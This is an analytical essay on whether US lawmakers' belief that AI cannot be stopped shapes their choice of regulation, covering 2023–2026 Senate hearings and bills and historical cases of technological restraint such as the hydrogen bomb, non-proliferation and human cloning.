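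Investors did not treat the announcement as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading that day, according to Parekh. Investors may have expected that the delay would cost Anthropic little money, or that a law slowing every AI company would follow.

By early December no such law existed, though members of Congress had proposed several bills. There was also little sign that AI progress was slowing. In June Anthropic had reported that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every four months. On 20 November METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Most of Anthropic's measures were too recent to have affected that figure.

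## How lawmakers who think AI unstoppable choose among regulations

Several US senators who wanted to regulate AI have said that nobody can stop it. Leach (2026) argues in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that senators took this idea from the technology industry and that it led them to dismiss stronger laws. The hearing transcripts support only part of that argument. Senators dismissed a pause, but some called for licensing at the same hearings.

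Leach analysed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped short passages by theme. Industry witnesses and senators kept returning to the ideas that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to protect American values.

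The paper describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but its figures conflict. It gives a total of 21 witnesses, then says that ten of sixteen came from industry. Of the 21 in its appendix, it lists eight only as industry, three as both industry and research, and two as former industry staff, which makes 13. It lists a fourteenth, David Evan Harris, under academia and civil society, but he had worked at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, for five years. Industry's share was therefore between 38 percent (eight witnesses) and 67 percent (14). The lower figure better measures its influence, since some of the former employees came to criticise the companies they had left.

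### What the senators said about stopping AI

To illustrate the spread of the idea, Leach cites William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, who told the subcommittee that the AI genie was already out of the bottle. Leach then quotes Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, who said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". But Booker spoke first, on 16 May 2023 (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, official transcript), and Dally testified on 12 September (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). Booker may have picked up the idea from Sam Altman, who also testified in May and whose testimony Leach reads as taking AI's arrival for granted, or he may already have held it.

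Another exchange in May fits Leach's argument better. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether companies should pause for six months, as an open letter had proposed that March. Christina Montgomery, a witness from IBM, preferred to concentrate on ethics. Hawley asked whether a pause wouldn't help people develop safety standards, and she doubted that it was practical. He said her point about practicality led him to his next subject, whether a new agency would work or whether Congress should simply let people sue AI companies. Her doubt may have turned him from a pause to other policies, though he may only have wanted to move on.

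Near the end of that hearing, its chairman, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, warned that scientists elsewhere would not pause and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. Booker added that there would be no pause because no enforcement body could impose one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the open letter, agreed that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed to draw attention to the dangers.

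None of these remarks requires AI to be unstoppable. Booker's reason was that no body exists to enforce a pause, but Congress could help create one. Blumenthal expected rivals to carry on, so his reason was conditional inevitability. He also said he would be very worried about "a flat stop sign", so he objected to a pause because he thought it dangerous as well as unlikely to succeed.

Leach's main evidence about Blumenthal comes from the hearing of 25 July 2023. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. The quotation matches the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023). Blumenthal was predicting what people would do without rules, and he was holding the hearing in order to write rules.

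In his opening statement that day, Blumenthal came closer to calling AI inevitable without qualification. He described its development as an "inexorable flow" that was real even if people condemned or regretted it. Moments later he proposed licences for companies doing high-risk AI development, testing by outsiders and legal limits on some uses. His office's press release, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, led with his warning about what AI would do unless people acted to control it.

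Leach concludes that Blumenthal's belief led him to expect no legislation to slow AI "or meaningfully shape" it. The transcripts contradict the part about shaping. On 12 September, Blumenthal told the subcommittee that there would certainly be regulation, and that the only questions were how soon and what kind.

### Licensing without a pause

Blumenthal and Hawley had published an outline for a law five days earlier, according to the AI policy database AGORA's entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to manage risks, test models before release, control the data they used and report harmful incidents. The body could audit companies that applied for a licence. The senators also wanted to limit exports of advanced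 models and chips to China and Russia, and to let injured people sue.

This was a proposal for restraint, though the outline did not specify whether a company would need approval before training a model or only before releasing it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed licensing at the September hearing, with approval required before release. Under that approach, a company could have trained any model as long as it did not release it.

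Nothing Blumenthal said at these hearings suggests that he had ever favoured a pause, and senators were already discussing licences in May, when Peter Welch of Vermont compared AI systems to nuclear reactors, which nobody may build without a licence. There is therefore not enough evidence here to say that the belief moved Blumenthal from a pause to licensing. But he clearly still supported restraint after dismissing a pause. He was still promoting licences a year later, at the hearing of 17 September 2024 recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024).

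Some senators thought AI was advancing relentlessly and saw that as a reason to regulate it. Booker made his genie remark while asking Marcus how to set up an agency. Earlier he had pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars, and called it unacceptable for Congress to do nothing about an equally transformative technology. Welch thought Congress could never keep up with the speed of technology, so it needed a specialised agency to do so.

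Marcus saw no need to halt research, but he wanted companies to show that a product was safe before releasing it to something like 100 million people. They could try it on one million or ten million first and find the problems sooner. Such a limit on release can work even if every laboratory in the world continues its research.

The belief may have discouraged any discussion of outright bans. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, urged the subcommittee in September 2023 to "resist the idea that AI is inevitable". He argued that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a particular system should exist. He wanted to prohibit emotion recognition, biometric surveillance in public, predictive policing and social scoring. Blumenthal and Hawley's outline included prohibitions on harmful uses, such as sexual deepfakes of real people, but did not prohibit companies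 from building particular kinds of models.

Hartzog's examples are narrower than advanced AI. A legislature can ban predictive policing, for instance, by telling its own police to stop using it. A senator might reasonably think that this is feasible and that a worldwide ban on superintelligence is not, but it would be a mistake to reject the policing ban because of doubts about the worldwide one.

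Supporters of a pause also asked for something fairly close to licensing. On the day of Blumenthal's July remark, the Future of Life Institute's *Oversight of AI* (2023) quoted the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, as wanting the federal government to be able to impose a pause. Booker had said in May that no body existed to enforce one. An agency that could withhold licences from the most powerful models would have partly filled that gap.

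### Unstoppable but easily stifled

Leach points out a contradiction in the industry's testimony. Industry representatives said that AI was inevitable, but also that heavy regulation could stifle it. Montgomery, for example, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, to avoid hindering innovation.

Someone can hold both claims by thinking that the world will get advanced AI regardless, and that American rules would decide whether American companies build it first. Altman took roughly this position in May 2023, when he said one danger of a new agency was that it could slow American industry while China or someone else moved faster. Dally similarly testified that no country or company controlled a choke point in AI development, and that developers abroad had alternatives to American technology. Nvidia sells chips around the world, so it had a commercial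 interest in senators believing that export controls would achieve little.

This defence works only if rivals could quickly take the lead. At the July hearing, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had just visited Chinese institutions, told senators that people had slightly overstated the threat from China and that its developers were mostly building inferior copies of American systems. If he was right, no rival was ready to take the lead, so claims that regulation would badly hold back American AI were evidence that advanced AI was not inevitable.

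Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, told senators in 2024 that people used competition with China as an "all-purpose excuse to not regulate". She argued that China regulated its own AI companies quite heavily and was struggling to get advanced chips. She added that light rules might help American companies by making consumers trust AI more. Her proposals, such as transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, were mild enough that the argument about competition with China hardly applied to them.

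Conditional inevitability can even support binding rules. Harris told the same hearing that in 2018 Facebook set out to show people fewer viral videos and more posts from friends, and that TikTok supplied the viral videos instead. Facebook's owner later returned to such videos to win users from TikTok. Harris concluded that voluntary restraint fails because a less responsible company takes the business, so the law must bind everyone. An AI executive who says "if we stop, someone else will build it" describes the same problem, and a law that applied to every American developer would solve it within the United States.

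### Closing windows

Lawmakers also often say that AI will be harder to control later, which is easily confused with the claim that it is already too late to stop it. In 2024 Blumenthal argued for acting at once because he feared that AI was already getting out of control. Harris told him it was wrong to think that nothing could be done, because many of the worst uses, such as live deepfakes that could talk to millions of people at once, had yet to appear.

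The same reasoning is used to support both much stronger and much weaker policies. Miotti wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot. Scott Peters, a Democratic congressman from California, backed a bill on transparency and safety standards because "the window to get AI policy right is closing", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. This argument for acting quickly works only while people believe there is still time to act.

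### What studies of political language can prove

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, examine how groups' visions of AI's future narrow the policies those groups consider. They chose one text from each of three camps: people who fear extinction (MIRI's *The Problem*), people who want to speed technology up (the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*), and critics of AI's present harms (a statement of research principles from the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR).

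In their reading, each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its author's remedy. MIRI proposes a global "off switch" for superintelligence, Andreessen proposes free markets without regulatory obstruction, and DAIR proposes research led by the communities that AI affects. Each remedy largely excludes the others. A reader persuaded that only a worldwide halt can prevent extinction may see a rule on biased hiring software as a distraction, while one persuaded by Andreessen will see both the halt and the rule as obstacles.

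But Oldenburg and Papyshev use determinism in a very broad sense. They apply it even to the belief that disaster will follow unless governments act, which assumes that government action matters. They also see a subtle determinism in the European Union's AI Act because it sorts systems into risk categories in advance. Legislators can do that without thinking that AI is unstoppable, just as they can classify medicines without thinking that every drug must reach the market.

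Neither study shows that these ideas changed a policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know how the ideas reach policymakers, and suggest that researchers interview the people involved. Leach coded the testimony alone and gives examples of each theme without counting how often it appears. A second coder might have filed Booker's remark under support for a new agency. Senators also help decide who testifies, so they may agree with witnesses more because they invited people who shared their views than because the testimony persuaded them.

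The subcommittee's hearings did not end in a vote on a pause, so nobody can compare the votes of senators who called AI unstoppable with those of other senators on that question. In July 2025, the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation by 99 to 1, even though senators had heard for two years that rules would make America lose its lead over China. Senators had many possible reasons for rejecting the ban, including states' rights and the protection of children, but someone who had read only the speeches about China might have predicted a closer vote.

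### State laws and the American lead

The campaign to override, or preempt, state laws continued after that vote. Its best-known argument has little to do with inevitability. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas wanted federal rules to prevent a chaotic patchwork of state ones. People who make this argument think laws can impose real costs on AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that laws don't affect AI's progress.

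In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. His reasons, quoted by ArcaMax, were to promote innovation, protect Americans from new risks and keep the United States in the lead. Wanting the country to lead can support a race argument, but people can want that whether or not they think AI can be stopped. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft could have overridden several state laws, including three aimed at developers of the most advanced models.

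In July Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the core of the June draft. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that core consists of transparency rules, independent audits, incident reporting and an emergency power for the government. The bill narrowed the draft's proposed override of state law from AI development in general to three specific areas.

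The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers developing and storing a model as well as releasing it. The bill's sponsors were therefore prepared to regulate AI before any customer had used it, which matters if the greatest danger comes from systems that companies use internally to build more advanced ones.

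### A voluntary system with the effect of licensing

The Trump administration's language was closest to the race argument. A January 2025 executive order called for decisive action to keep the country's global lead in AI, and Oldenburg and Papyshev read it as treating regulation mainly as a hindrance. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement.

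The Commerce Department went further that month, using export controls to take Anthropic's best models off the market. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result was licensing in practice.

An administration that describes AI as a race can therefore still hold back its own country's leading companies. Blocking a release can fit with trying to win the race, because the company can keep training its next model, and officials worried about foreign rivals have a reason to keep dangerous models away from those rivals. But race rhetoric is a poor guide to which restraints a government will use.

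Critics in Congress objected mainly to how the government used its power. In August, five Democratic senators demanded answers about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A licensing law would at least have to specify who decides and on what grounds, while an administration that avoids the word "licensing" can block a model without committing to either.

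### The bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so by then the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had given up much of what they wanted in June. The table adds a fourth bill, which would go much further.

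| Proposal | What distinguishes it | What it would try to control |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | No binding federal safety standards | Dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Official approval before an advanced model's release | Release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Release and pace |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligence and its listed precursors, with a pause on advanced development | Whether anyone builds it |

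Someone certain that advanced AI will arrive could support any of the first three proposals, and so could someone who thinks Congress could prevent it but doesn't want it to. A bill's provisions are therefore weak evidence of whether its sponsors believe advanced AI is inevitable.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to treating the speed of AI progress as a political choice, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of the software tasks AI can complete would grow 32-fold in that time.

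Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the superintelligence ban in September. If superintelligence were certain to arrive whatever lawmakers did, the case for the ban would fail, but opponents can also attack it on other grounds. An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill was so broad that it would criminalise existing AI. It also reported that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Narrowing the bill would answer Reason's objection, but it would not persuade someone who thinks that China would continue developing the technology anyway.

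Other lawmakers took up the AI employees' petition of July 2026, which asked for tools to slow development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response. The Act would have a federal testing centre track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Governments would need such measurements to know when to slow development and whether companies had done so, though the Act itself would not slow it.

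In September, state legislators called for a joint pacing framework under which companies would hold development back until safety research caught up, with independent checks, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Sen. Wiener. They asked companies to agree to this voluntarily, although their own states' AI safety laws were binding.

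### Governments outside the United States

If belief in AI's inevitability led governments to one kind of regulation, countries that share the belief should have similar rules. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022), as summarised by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. In these strategies, all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and used uncertainty about its future to argue that the state should lead and intervene.

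Their policies still differed. China's government included AI in its central plans for industry and social stability. France and Germany came under the EU's AI Act, which bans a few uses, including some forms of social scoring, and sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The United States had no comparable national law. Four countries are too few to rule out that the shared idea had some influence on policy, and a strategy written to attract investment may not reveal what officials believe. But political institutions and national aims evidently had a large effect on how each government acted on the same idea.

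Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that such strategies can lock governments into pursuing AI, because officials who have spent money on it need results to justify the spending. Van Lente and Rip found that researchers' promises had a similar effect.

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office published the speech as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham warned that AI might soon start to improve itself without human direction, and proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. These aims concern how people build and use AI, so a government could support all four while expecting advanced AI to arrive on schedule.

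Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). That order fits the belief that one country's rules achieve little while others keep developing AI. But it also postpones the domestic bill that a parliamentary committee called for in September. Britain could require companies to report incidents there without waiting for other countries.

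## Past technologies that were called unstoppable

People called earlier technologies unstoppable, as some lawmakers now do with AI, and enough time has passed to check several of those claims. Because famous arms races and treaties come to mind easily, this section uses three criteria to choose cases. Someone influential must have said at the time that nobody could stop the technology, decision makers must have had a real chance to hold back, and the result must now be clear. Four cases meet these criteria. The table adds three others for comparison, in which people tried restraint but claims of inevitability had little influence on the decision.

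| Case | Did decision makers accept that it was unstoppable? | Did restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Mostly yes | Neither side tried it |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, from 1963 | No | Mostly |
| Supersonic airliners, 1969–71 | The president did, Congress did not | In the United States, but not abroad |
| Human cloning, from 1997 | No | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Biological weapons, from 1969 | Claim not central | In the United States, but not in the Soviet Union |
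| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Claim not central | Yes, for the few months intended |
| Births from edited embryos, from 2015 | Claim not central | Mostly, with one known breach |

In the first four cases, restraint held at least partly wherever decision makers rejected the claim that the technology was unstoppable. They may have rejected it because restraint looked easier there, so the pattern doesn't show that their scepticism caused restraint to hold. Decision makers who accept the claim usually don't try restraint, so nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

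### The hydrogen bomb

In October 1945 the physicist Edward Teller wrote to his colleague Enrico Fermi that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, they could not prevent it and could only delay it by some years. Such a bomb uses an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite heavy hydrogen. Adding more of this cheap fuel makes the explosion bigger, with no obvious limit. American work on the idea went slowly until 23 September 1949, when President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb.

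Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission, then pressed for an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". The Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. Eight of the committee's members met on 29 and 30 October, and none would endorse the effort, even though the committee's report (1949) gave a determined programme a better than even chance of success within five years.

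Their main objection was that a weapon able to devastate hundreds of square miles would be useful mostly for killing civilians. They also knew of no peaceful use for it, and did not know whether it would destroy more per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs. Six of the eight wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build one. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought a pledge could work even without inspectors, because a country would have to test the weapon to develop it, and others would very probably detect the test.

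The six also answered the argument that the Russians might build it anyway. They thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union would have the bomb within a decade, but their case did not depend on that. They wrote that an American programme would not deter the Russians from trying, and that if the Russians used the weapon, America's large stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. They therefore disputed that building the bomb second would be much worse than building it first.

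The five commissioners disagreed. On 9 November 1949 their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman a joint memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, in which he and two others advised against building the bomb for the time being. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow in secret about international controls, then go ahead if that failed. Yet all five accepted that the Russians knew the ideas involved and could probably build the bomb about as fast as the Americans could. Henry Smyth, who voted against building it, doubted that it would give America a military advantage even if the Russians had it. He added that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed.

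Supporters of the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", rejected the idea that the United States could tolerate being second to build it. Senator Brien McMahon, in *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*, asked why the advisers considered the weapon uniquely terrible if it would achieve no more than existing bombs. He calculated that matching one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles would take about 143 ordinary atomic bombs, so America's whole stockpile might fall short. But he also gave Moscow's area as about 120 square miles, which 17 or 18 ordinary bombs would have covered by his own ratio. His argument about timing was stronger. American and British intelligence had just misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by three years, which made any estimate of a ten-year wait look complacent.

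On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) made what amounts to the race argument to the defence secretary. They wrote that an American decision not to develop the bomb "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere", and that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have it. Two days later Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, added that a Soviet project begun some years earlier might already be well advanced. He thought a government of atheists was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds, and that the Kremlin would not believe an American renunciation.

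On 31 January 1950, Truman announced his decision in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), saying that work on the weapon would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for the international control of atomic energy. In a narrower letter to Lilienthal that day (*Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*), he told the Atomic Energy Commission to find out whether the bomb was technically feasible and left the scale and pace of the work to it and the Defense Department. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council policy review that Truman ordered at the same time, quotes his advisers as asking whether a feasibility programme would prejudge the bigger decisions to come. Within six weeks, Truman had also approved plans for production.

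### Whether the belief decided the matter, and whether it was right

Two accounts of the final meeting on the hydrogen bomb differ on why Truman said he had no choice. In a widely repeated one, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. In Lilienthal's diary, Truman complained that there had been so much talk in Congress and elsewhere, and people were so excited, that he had no alternative. The diary puts more weight on American politics, but both accounts could be true, since people were excited because they feared the Soviet Union.

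The three commissioners who voted against building the bomb also believed the Russians could build one, so that belief was not enough by itself to decide the question. The two sides disagreed about how bad a Soviet monopoly would be. The Joint Chiefs also listed advantages that didn't depend on a Soviet bomb, such as having the most powerful offensive weapon available, so they might have wanted it anyway. The belief probably had a large influence on Truman's decision, or at least on how urgent he thought it was.

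The prediction was correct. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that used some fusion in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. A Soviet team had been working on the problem since 1948, so Truman's order can't have started its work.

It is unclear whether American restraint would have changed anything. Neither government held back or ever raised the possibility with the other, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness. That supports Strauss's view of an unconditional promise, but it is less relevant to a test ban, which each side could have verified for itself and which might have become possible after Stalin died in March 1953.

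The advisers' claim that America could safely come second holds up fairly well. In the 1970s, Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* concluded that the committee had been basically correct, although York had himself directed a laboratory that designed hydrogen bombs. In the same month as its first hydrogen bomb, the United States tested an ordinary fission bomb about 30 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. A few of those would have destroyed any Soviet city. The political effect of a Soviet lead, which Dean had feared would shake America's allies in Western Europe, is harder to judge than the military balance.

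Oppenheimer changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb in 1951. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, he did so largely because he had come to see a Soviet one as inevitable. But Teller and Stanislaw Ulam also found a workable design that year, and Oppenheimer later testified that it was too "technically sweet" to argue against.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

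In March 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons, a reporter asked President Kennedy if he still had any hope of an agreement to ban nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was haunted by the feeling that, "unless we are successful", there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He gave this forecast as his reason for continuing to seek a ban. That summer the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all tests except those underground.

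After China tested a nuclear bomb in October 1964, some American officials responded much like people who think AI cannot be stopped. According to Arms Control Wonk (2009), the State Department had been urging the White House to give allies, especially West Germany and Japan, their own nuclear weapons. President Johnson set up a Committee on Nuclear Proliferation under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary. Its members disagreed at first about whether to try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

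By January 1965 they agreed unanimously that the United States should try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They warned that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return", and that a decision by India or Japan to build a bomb would probably set off a chain reaction. They admitted that even a major effort might fail, but judged that partial success would be worth the effort. In the futility calculation, a benefit this large justifies the attempt even if the chance of success is modest.

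The committee recommended a treaty against acquiring or passing on nuclear weapons, along with measures to address each country's reasons for wanting them. India, for example, might get a promise of help if it came under nuclear attack, and support for scientific projects that would bring prestige without a bomb. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had "real doubts" about the recommendations, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the report. The White House kept the report quiet, but the United States did negotiate such a treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968.

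The political scientist Nicholas Miller (2015) uses government archives to argue that fear of a chain reaction, in which one country's nuclear weapons would lead others to build their own, was crucial to American efforts to limit their spread. In the 1950s and early 1960s, American officials had little fear of this and favoured sharing nuclear weapons with allies. After the Chinese nuclear test they feared it more, gave up those plans and concluded the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On his account, the forecast that nuclear weapons would spread helped produce the policy that limited their spread.

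By 1975 there were about seven nuclear states, counting India, which had tested a device the year before, and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb. Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the total to nine. South Africa built six weapons and dismantled them. The Gilpatric committee had named seven countries as possible future owners of the bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan built one, while West Germany, Japan, Egypt and Sweden did not.

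It is hard to say how much of this was due to the treaty. According to the Wilson Center, State Department analysts had thought West Germany and even Sweden were likely to build weapons, and those fears proved unfounded. The forecasts may have been too high to begin with. American protection also reduced West Germany's and Japan's need for a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced that it was leaving before it tested a weapon, so the treaty may mostly have bound countries that were willing to accept its limits. Even then, it gave each of them some assurance, backed by inspections, that its neighbours were not building weapons.

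The treaty did not take nuclear weapons away from the countries that already had them. It is therefore much stronger evidence that a few leading powers can keep a dangerous technology from spreading than that they can agree to do without it.

### Biological weapons and supersonic airliners

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. A treaty banning the weapons followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

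This is the most discouraging case for anyone who would rely on an AI treaty without inspections. The 1972 treaty had no means of checking compliance, and weapons laboratories look much like vaccine laboratories. Still, the American decision was not a mistake, even though the Soviets cheated, because the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and lost little by giving up biological ones. Oppenheimer's committee had reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb.

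Two months before he renounced biological weapons, Nixon used the race argument to support a civilian technology, the supersonic airliner. Britain and France were building Concorde, and the Soviet Union had its own supersonic aircraft. Nixon said that such airliners were going to be built, and that the question was whether the world would fly in American ones or in other countries'. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to stop funding the American airliner because of its cost, its noise and its possible effects on the atmosphere.

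Nixon's prediction was right, since Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. But staying out did America no harm. Only 14 Concordes went into airline service, while Boeing sold large numbers of slower aircraft. The United States also made Concorde harder to sell by banning civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which closed most American routes to it. Congress's decision kept America out of the business for half a century but did not settle the matter for good. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the repeal of the overland ban, and an American company, Boom Supersonic, is developing a new supersonic airliner.

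### Gene splicing, cloning and edited embryos

The pause that most resembles current proposals for AI was over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks better, and as far as anyone knows, researchers did. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, with stricter rules for more dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US government issued binding guidelines for the research it funded, which it relaxed as evidence accumulated that most experiments were safe.

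The pause lasted seven months and required little sacrifice from a small field whose members mostly knew one another and depended on public grants. Almost nobody was making money from the technique yet. The pause shows that scientists can stop together when they expect to start again soon, but it is less useful for judging a long halt in an industry with trillions of dollars at stake.

Human cloning is the clearest example of a failed claim of inevitability. After scientists in Edinburgh announced Dolly, the cloned sheep, President Clinton suspended federal funding for human cloning. In 1998 the physicist Richard Seed, who planned to clone people, said "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, found the remark in WIRED magazine's archives. Andy Grove of Intel said much the same about technology in general in WIRED that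 year. Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so the technical barrier is much lower, but by 2026 nobody had produced credible evidence of a cloned person. Many countries prohibit human cloning. The United States has no federal law against it and has relied on state laws, drug regulators and the disapproval of other scientists.

Seed's prediction may have failed partly because few people want a clone. Editing the genes of embryos, which makes changes that children can pass on to their own children, has a stronger appeal because it might prevent inherited disease, and restraint has been less complete. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a third child followed. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Many people feared a rush of imitators at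 the time, but no other such birth had come to light by 2026. Commercial pressure is only now beginning. Congress has used the annual budget since 2015 to stop regulators from considering trials, but by late 2025 American start-ups had raised money to develop the technique.

### Systematic collections

Seven cases chosen by hand can't show how common restraint is. Two larger collections from AI Impacts offer somewhat more evidence. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. This excludes companies that drop a product because it might bankrupt them. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three cases in detail. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up.

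| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Accidents, local protests and then national politics |
| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards |

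AI Impacts' summary of the lessons, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, attributes much of the restraint to social norms backed by enforceable rules. For example, a drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers would have risked its standing in medicine and perhaps its existence. Regulators also have lopsided incentives, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but seldom credit them for approving something useful.

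Limits on using a technology can slow its development. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as countries built more of them. After that, opposition and regulation reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, and the high cost became another reason not to build. If AI followed this pattern, a licensing system that limited releases would also slow research. AI Impacts is very unsure that AI would follow it, because a company may be able to make its models much more capable without releasing them.

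Norms can also break down quickly. Geoengineering research was close to taboo among climate scientists until 2006, but the number of papers then grew more than twentyfold within about two years.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has compiled a long list, still in progress, of possible cases in which a technology was held back. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he notes that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they began or considered. He also includes radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, and Teller's plan for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. In another of his cases, a false belief alone was enough to hold back a technology. Investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought that Parliament had outlawed them.

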